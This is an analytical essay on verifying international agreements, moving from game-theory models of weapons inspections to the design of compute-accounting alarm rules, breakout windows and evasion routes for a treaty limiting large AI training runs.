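*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may be developing advanced weapons. The big power's leader is a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power's leader is usually normal but has a small chance of being "crazy," meaning likely to share weapons with terrorists. Neither leader knows the other's type. Inspectors never make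 mistakes and cost little, but they can enter only if the small power lets them.

The model's key assumption is that the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed small power alone. If inspections always reveal the truth, an opportunistic big power attacks whenever it finds no weapons, so the small power always tries to arm. If the small power refuses all inspections, the big power's doubt protects it even when it has no weapons. An armed small power also refuses, because revealing its weapons could make the big power think that the small power's leader is crazy.

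When weapons are expensive enough, a normal leader who refuses inspections invests only some of the time. The big power then attacks with probability

cost of the program / (chance that it succeeds × harm that the weapons would avert in an attack).

If a programme costs 20, works half the time and averts 100 of harm when it works, the probability of attack is 40%. The small power would always invest if the probability were higher, and a normal leader would never invest if it were lower.

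Armed and unarmed countries both refuse inspections in this equilibrium, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the big power no evidence about whether the country is armed. In another equilibrium, opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves send a conciliatory message, and the demand makes the small power more likely to arm.

Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack an armed country by mistake, which can leave the small power worse off than if it had disclosed everything. The conventional case for inspections holds if weapons are so expensive that a country would not build them even under full inspection.

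Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the model with Iraq and Israel but do not test it. They note that Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons, even after telling his inner circle that there were none. He thought removing the doubt would embolden his enemies. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) shows that a country may also stay ambiguous about its strength when one adversary would attack it for being weak and another for becoming strong.

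### Secrets that inspections expose

Coe and Vaynman give a different reason for refusing inspectors: what inspectors learn may help the other side in a conflict. In their model, one state can arm and another monitors it. The first state chooses whether to allow inspections, which make secret arming easier to detect but may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or arms race.

A deal then has to meet two requirements. The first is enough transparency to deter cheating. Let r be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, t the chance that monitoring detects an attempt, S the total gain from having a deal, and T what the cheater gains by arming successfully instead of being punished. If arming itself costs almost nothing, the requirement is

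r + t(1 − r) ≥ rT/S.

If T is four times S and r = 10%, monitoring must detect at least a third of attempts. If arming is twice as fast, so that r = 20%, monitoring must detect at least three quarters.

The second requirement is security: inspections must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather use the information against the other state than keep the deal. If the least intrusive inspections that deter cheating already reveal too much, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could become transparent enough that cheating was no longer worthwhile.

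They compare this prediction with three periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed those inspections partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material.

During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, and negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This case supports the theory well, because the type of weapon stayed the same while the inspections changed. But Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military was exaggerating the risk, so a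 change in domestic politics may explain part of the agreement.

Iraq is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and could use what inspectors learned about his security. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with his palaces or the Special Security Office, which protected him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had none by the time of the 2003 invasion.

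The pattern of obstruction fits this explanation better than a general wish to keep enemies guessing. The pattern isn't decisive evidence, though, because the same office was also responsible for concealing weapons programs. Saddam could have had both motives.

Coe and Vaynman also reject Debs and Monteiro's view that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost and established that the programs had stopped. This shows that enough access can settle the question, but the group had that access only because the regime had fallen.

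The model doesn't account for false alarms. Its monitoring can miss cheating but never wrongly indicates it. If false alarms were possible, a compliant state that allowed inspections could expose its secrets and still be wrongly accused.

As one remedy, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether the state is complying. This would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret.

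## Applying the models to an agreement on AI training

A third party that reported only whether a state was complying with an AI agreement would need evidence to inspect. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would mostly provide evidence of where chips are, how much power they draw and what they compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the table shows how many of them include each kind of evidence.

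| Evidence | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centers | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Reports on the use of computing power | 5 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Rerunning declared jobs | 3 |

Some verification methods need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who count the chips in each data center and install cameras to show that no chips are removed. The operator also keeps a register of the jobs the chips ran, and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Most of the other methods still need years of research.

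*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' work into four tasks: checking that declared jobs are real, that those jobs follow the rules, that declared data centers do nothing else, and that no large data center is missing from the declarations. A violator has to get past only one of these checks, so the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Inspectors could check declarations every few months or every few days. Checking ten times as often costs about ten times as much, and detecting a violation a few hours sooner is worth little if requests for clarification and political discussions take days.

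As of early December 2026 there is still no agreement to limit AI training, and recent talks between governments have dealt with other matters. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They will use it to set up a channel for AI incidents and share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's report on the summit, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no training limits or inspections.

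Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in June that a real pause would require companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). On December 6 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but thought it worth trying (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

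### How long a forbidden run takes

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The smallest banned run would then need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 413,000 chip-weeks. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the breakout window in weeks. The table also covers the lower and higher limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

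| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 2,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |

A stricter limit therefore gives the inspector less time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations and compensates by monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach that limit. Capping a cluster's speed also gives the inspector more time. One proposal in the comparison combines a limit of 10²⁷ operations with a cap of 10²⁰ operations a second, so a run that exceeds the limit but stays within the cap takes at least 116 days.

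Better algorithms and faster chips both shorten the window. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the operations, or each chip works twice as fast, the 145-day run takes 72 days. Koopmanschap and Barten name both trends but don't estimate the pace of either. They cite a recent count by the research group Epoch AI of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One million of those chips, at the speed assumed here, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days.

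*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The panel could lower it when a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing. This keeps the ban aimed at the same abilities, but each reduction shortens the breakout window. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cut the window for 20,000 chips from 145 days to 14.

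### What three runs would reveal

Suppose the inspected country declares 500,000 chips, and the gap between metered and declared computing has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or 20,000 chips, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that the weekly errors are independent and average zero, and that each report arrives as soon as the week ends. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has measured the error in such a system.

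The log evidence that a run produces before it finishes is the information rate D multiplied by the length of the run. With N chips in the run, a standard deviation of s chips and a total requirement of W chip-weeks, that is

(N/s)² / 2 × W/N = NW / (2s²).

Using a tenth as many chips makes the run ten times as long but cuts the weekly evidence to a hundredth, so the total evidence from the run falls to a tenth. An inspector that accepts one false alarm in ten years (520 weeks) needs about ln(520) = 6.25 units of evidence, by Lorden's relation for rare false alarms.

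| | 100,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 4.1 weeks | 20.7 weeks | 207 weeks |
| Signal strength δ | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Evidence per week | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Evidence before completion | 52 | 10 | 1 |
| Time to reach 6.25 units | first report | 12.5 weeks | 1,250 weeks |
| Time left for a response | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | none |

Even a test that looks at one report at a time, with the same rate of false alarms, detects the fast run on the first report 98% of the time. But if reports take a week to file, only two weeks remain for a response. CUSUM detected the 20,000-chip run from the earlier examples in about nine weeks on average, so 11 weeks would remain instead of eight.

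The figure of 1,250 weeks for the slow run can't be right, because the test would raise a false alarm after 520 weeks on average even if the country complied. A CUSUM designed for the 20,000-chip run takes about 250 weeks on average to detect the slow run, which finishes nearly a year before that. The test has about a 55% chance of raising an alarm before the run finishes, but a compliant country has a 33% chance of an alarm over the same four years, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of cheating.

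### How response time decides the violator's route

If a response takes six weeks, the inspector can stop the middle run but not the fast one. The table covers runs of other sizes, using the same CUSUM with one false alarm in ten years. It lists the runs for which the alarm comes, on average, early enough to stop them.

| Time a response needs | Runs it can stop |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7,000 to 140,000 chips |
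| 6 weeks | 8,000 to 45,000 chips |
| 12 weeks | 12,000 to 18,000 chips |

If the response takes more than about 13 weeks, the average alarm comes too late for a run of any of these sizes. A violator would avoid the range in which it can be stopped. Facing a six-week response, it could use 50,000 chips and finish in eight weeks, or use 7,000 and finish in a little over a year. It doesn't need to go as slowly as the 2,000-chip run. (A run on 1,000 chips would last eight years and would probably meet a false alarm along the way.)

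The faster route almost guarantees that the inspector will detect the violation, so it suits a government that expects the finished model to protect it from any penalty. A government that would still fear sanctions has more reason to take the slow route. Cutting the response time from six weeks to two would force a violator on the fast route to obtain nearly 100,000 more chips, but would hardly affect the slow route. The inspector needs more accurate accounting to close the slow route. Halving the standard deviation would quadruple the evidence from every run.

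Progress in algorithms would soon make these limits obsolete. If the same model took half as many operations to train, an alarm would leave, on average, less than two weeks to respond to any of these runs, however many chips the violator used. An alarm rule that worked when the agreement began could therefore stop working even if the meters and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

### Errors that sites share

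The assumption of independent weekly errors is probably the weakest part of the illustration. Suppose the 500,000 chips are in 100 equal data centers and each center's gap has an independent error of 4%, or 200 chips. The errors would mostly cancel out, and the national total would have a standard deviation of only 2,000 chips. Even the slow run would then shift each week's gap by one standard deviation, and CUSUM would detect it after about nine weeks. A national error of 20,000 chips is plausible only if the data centers' errors tend to go in the same direction at the same time. Such errors are also likely to last more than a week.

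The accounting method itself could cause them. Inspectors can't read a chip's work directly from a power meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work, its utilization, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. One of its three accounting methods counts the hours that chips were active and compares them with

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization).

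Suppose the inspector assumes 50% utilization, but an honest country achieves only 45%. A tenth of its chip-hours would then appear unexplained, as if it were using 50,000 chips for a secret run. CUSUM would raise an alarm within about three weeks. If the inspector assumes 40% instead and the country achieves 50%, then 400,000 chips can do all the work that the formula attributes to 500,000. The country could use the other 100,000 chips for a secret run, and no chip-hours would appear unexplained.

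The assumed utilization therefore sets both error rates before any statistical test begins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favors assuming a high utilization, so that violators can't hide extra work by running their chips more efficiently than assumed, and proposes helping honest operators reach that level. A second method estimates the number of operations from power measurements, and a third checks whether the pattern of power use matches the declared job. Disagreement between the methods could reveal a bias in one of them.

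Much smaller biases matter too. If the meters overstate computing by 1 percentage point, or 5,000 chips, the average time between false alarms falls from ten years to about two. If they understate it by the same amount, the average delay in detecting the 20,000-chip run rises from 9 weeks to 15. Detecting the slow run, which adds only 0.4 points, would require better calibration than anyone has shown to be possible.

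Large fleets have the same problem as large reprocessing plants. For a country with 5 million chips, the same 4% error means a standard deviation of 200,000 chips. The fast run would then produce about half a unit of evidence instead of 52.

### Chips outside the reports

The weekly reports cover only declared data centers. A run on hidden chips produces no gap, so the calculations above do not apply to it.

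Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many untraced chips could be available for such a run. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those, or 100,000 chips, would be enough for the 29-day run. Hiding that many in one place would be difficult, but they don't think inspectors could rule it out completely.

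Smaller sites are easier to hide. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A hidden site just below 10 megawatts could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

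Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the main hope of finding these sites. If they had a 2% chance each week of exposing a hidden run, whatever its size, they would expose 8% of the 100,000-chip runs in time, 34% of the 20,000-chip runs and 98% of the 2,000-chip runs. This evidence therefore helps most with the slowest runs, which must stay secret for four years and are the hardest to detect from the weekly accounts.

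But small sites also have fewer employees who might talk. If the weekly chance of exposure were proportional to the number of chips, and were 2% for 20,000 chips, the inspector would expose about a third of the runs of each size. The results for the slow route depend heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth, and there is little evidence either way.

Hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. If the parties can track every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible with today's few manufacturers, they need to search only for chips made before tracking began. But a government that joins without a thorough inventory of those chips would be unsure for years how many were hidden.

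### Runs spread over many sites

A violator could also split a training run across many declared data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, and that a ban would give violators a reason to train this way.

Comparing data centers would expose some of these runs. If four of the 100 centers devote all their chips to a secret run, their gaps will differ sharply from those of the other 96, and the inspector will notice at once. But if the violator takes 4% of the chips in every center, all the gaps rise together, as they would if every meter read too high. This is the kind of anomaly the inspector is most likely to blame on its own instruments.

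The violator could also split the work between two countries. If each contributes 10,000 chips and each country's reports have an error of 20,000, each set of reports provides a quarter as much evidence per week as before. Over the whole run, each set provides about 2.6 units, far below the 6.25 needed. Together they provide 5.2, so inspectors should pool the reports even when each country's figures look normal.

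Restricting the connections between chips would help with both forms of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. On its own, it would need about 62 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication are improving.

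### Candidate rules for weekly reports

No single test suits all three runs. The rules below apply to the illustrative country with 500,000 chips, after the parties have calibrated the meters. The "gap" is metered computing minus declared computing, expressed in chips.

| Rule | What the inspector calculates | Trigger | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single report | This week's gap | 62,000 chips | 20 years |
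| Running total | Last week's total plus this week's gap, minus 10,000; never below zero | 102,000 chip-weeks | 20 years |
| Yearly total | The sum of 52 weekly gaps | 185,000 chip-weeks | 10 years |

The first two rules together give roughly one false alarm in ten years. The single-report rule detects the fast run on its first report 97% of the time. Without that rule, the running total (CUSUM in units of chips) would often need a second week to detect this run, and the fast run leaves only three weeks to spare. The running total detects the 20,000-chip run after about ten and a half weeks on average.

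The yearly total is too weak a signal to justify an alarm. In any one year, it would exceed the trigger 29% of the time during the slow run and 10% of the time in a compliant country. Over four years, the chances of exceeding it at least once are 74% and 34%. That difference is large enough to help inspectors choose where to make extra visits.

Under these rules, the government that saw a 6% gap in one week should keep watching if the country has 500,000 chips and the running total was at zero. The gap is then 30,000 chips, which is less than half of the single-report trigger and adds 20,000 to the running total. Six such weeks in a row would set off the alarm.

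The rules would not work for much stricter limits. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 41,000 chip-weeks, so it would usually set off neither alarm even if the violator did all of it in one week. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a starting point, an agreement would need far more accurate accounts or some way of preventing the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several ways to prevent it, including chips with tamper-proof limits on their computing and chips that need a license to keep running.

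An alarm also does not have to lead directly to sanctions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity:

1. The inspector asks for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or organization more closely.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting people read the operator's code.
4. It demands that some or all of the country's AI chips shut down during the investigation.
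5. The parties impose part of a penalty.

The inspector can request clarification at a much lower running total. If it does so whenever the total reaches 40,000, a compliant country will receive a request about every nine months, and the 20,000-chip run will lead to one after four or five weeks on average. The operator then has time to find a faulty meter before the total gets near 102,000.

The right response to a full alarm depends on how common violations are. If a secret run begins in one year out of ten and the rules catch most of them, about half of all alarms are real. If one begins in one year out of a hundred, about one alarm in 11 is real. Under the posterior threshold of 0.2 used earlier, sanctions would be justified in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, if an inspection that is right 95% of the time confirmed the alarm, the probability of a violation would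 rise from one in 11 to about two in three.

If the running total set off the alarm, the inspector has time for that inspection, because the 20,000-chip run has about ten weeks left, enough for a three-week inspection and a six-week response. There isn't time if a single report set off the alarm, because a 100,000-chip run would finish in three weeks. The best response to a very large gap in one report is therefore a short shutdown while inspectors investigate. This would immediately stop a run on declared chips, and the inspector could reverse the shutdown. Because a short shutdown does limited damage, the other side is also more likely to believe that the inspector will carry it out.

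### Innocent causes and who pays for mistakes

A gap could have many innocent causes. An operator may run its chips inefficiently so that users get faster answers, or repeat calculations because that is quicker than storing the results. During one large training run, Meta saw its computing speed vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day. If a heat wave had a similar effect on a whole country for a week, the resulting gap of 5,000 to 10,000 chips would be several times the size of the slow run.

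A cloud customer could also start a banned run without the data center's owner or the government knowing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments to report violations, since a government should be able to discover one on its own territory before foreign inspectors do. If the government reports the run, the customer is probably to blame. A government that doesn't report it may be complicit, but it may also have missed the evidence, as the inspectors nearly did.

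A false alarm first harms the companies that own and rent the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in one of its estimates, shutting down 500,000 chips for a week costs about $170 million. The single-report rule would cause such a shutdown in a compliant country once every 20 years on average, which works out to about $8 million a year, a small amount for a national industry. Falling behind commercial competitors would do more harm, as would any exposure of trade secrets during an intrusive inspection.

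The harm from a miss is spread much more widely. A catastrophe caused by a secret run would also harm countries that never joined the agreement and had no say in the alarm rule. If the run gives the violator a military or economic advantage, its rivals bear most of the loss. The parties will disagree about M partly because each would suffer a different share of the harm.

The party that raises the alarm may bear little of F. A rival government could gain from shutting down a competitor's chips for a week. Requiring it to pay compensation for false alarms would remove that temptation. But, as in the inspection game, cheating would increase if the inspector lost more from a false alarm. A shared fund could compensate the companies affected without making the inspector reluctant to act, if an independent body rather than a rival decided when to raise the alarm.

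### The inputs that nobody knows

Every figure in the candidate rules depends on inputs that nobody has measured or agreed on. Some of them are open to measurement:

| Input | How the parties could estimate it | Effect if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the weekly gap | Trials in declared data centers | Doubling it cuts the evidence to a quarter |
| Shared and lasting errors | Jobs of known size at many sites | A constant bias of 1 point makes false alarms five times as common |
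| Hidden chips | Production records and a first inventory | The weekly reports miss any run on them |
| Operations needed for a dangerous model | Repeated tests of new models | Halving them halves both the breakout window and the evidence |
| Time a response takes | Joint exercises | Each lost week narrows the range of runs that it can stop |

Slower progress in algorithms would keep the fourth estimate valid for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten mention bans on some kinds of research as one way to slow it, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with them. A violation of such a ban might need few chips, so weekly accounts of computing would help little in detecting it.

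Trials can't provide F, M or the probability that a government will cheat, and they would leave some uncertainty about false alarms. If the errors were independent and normal, a year of weekly reports from honest data centers would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%. But the single-report rule and the very small α for a hundred sites would both still depend on an untested assumption about how often very large gaps occur.
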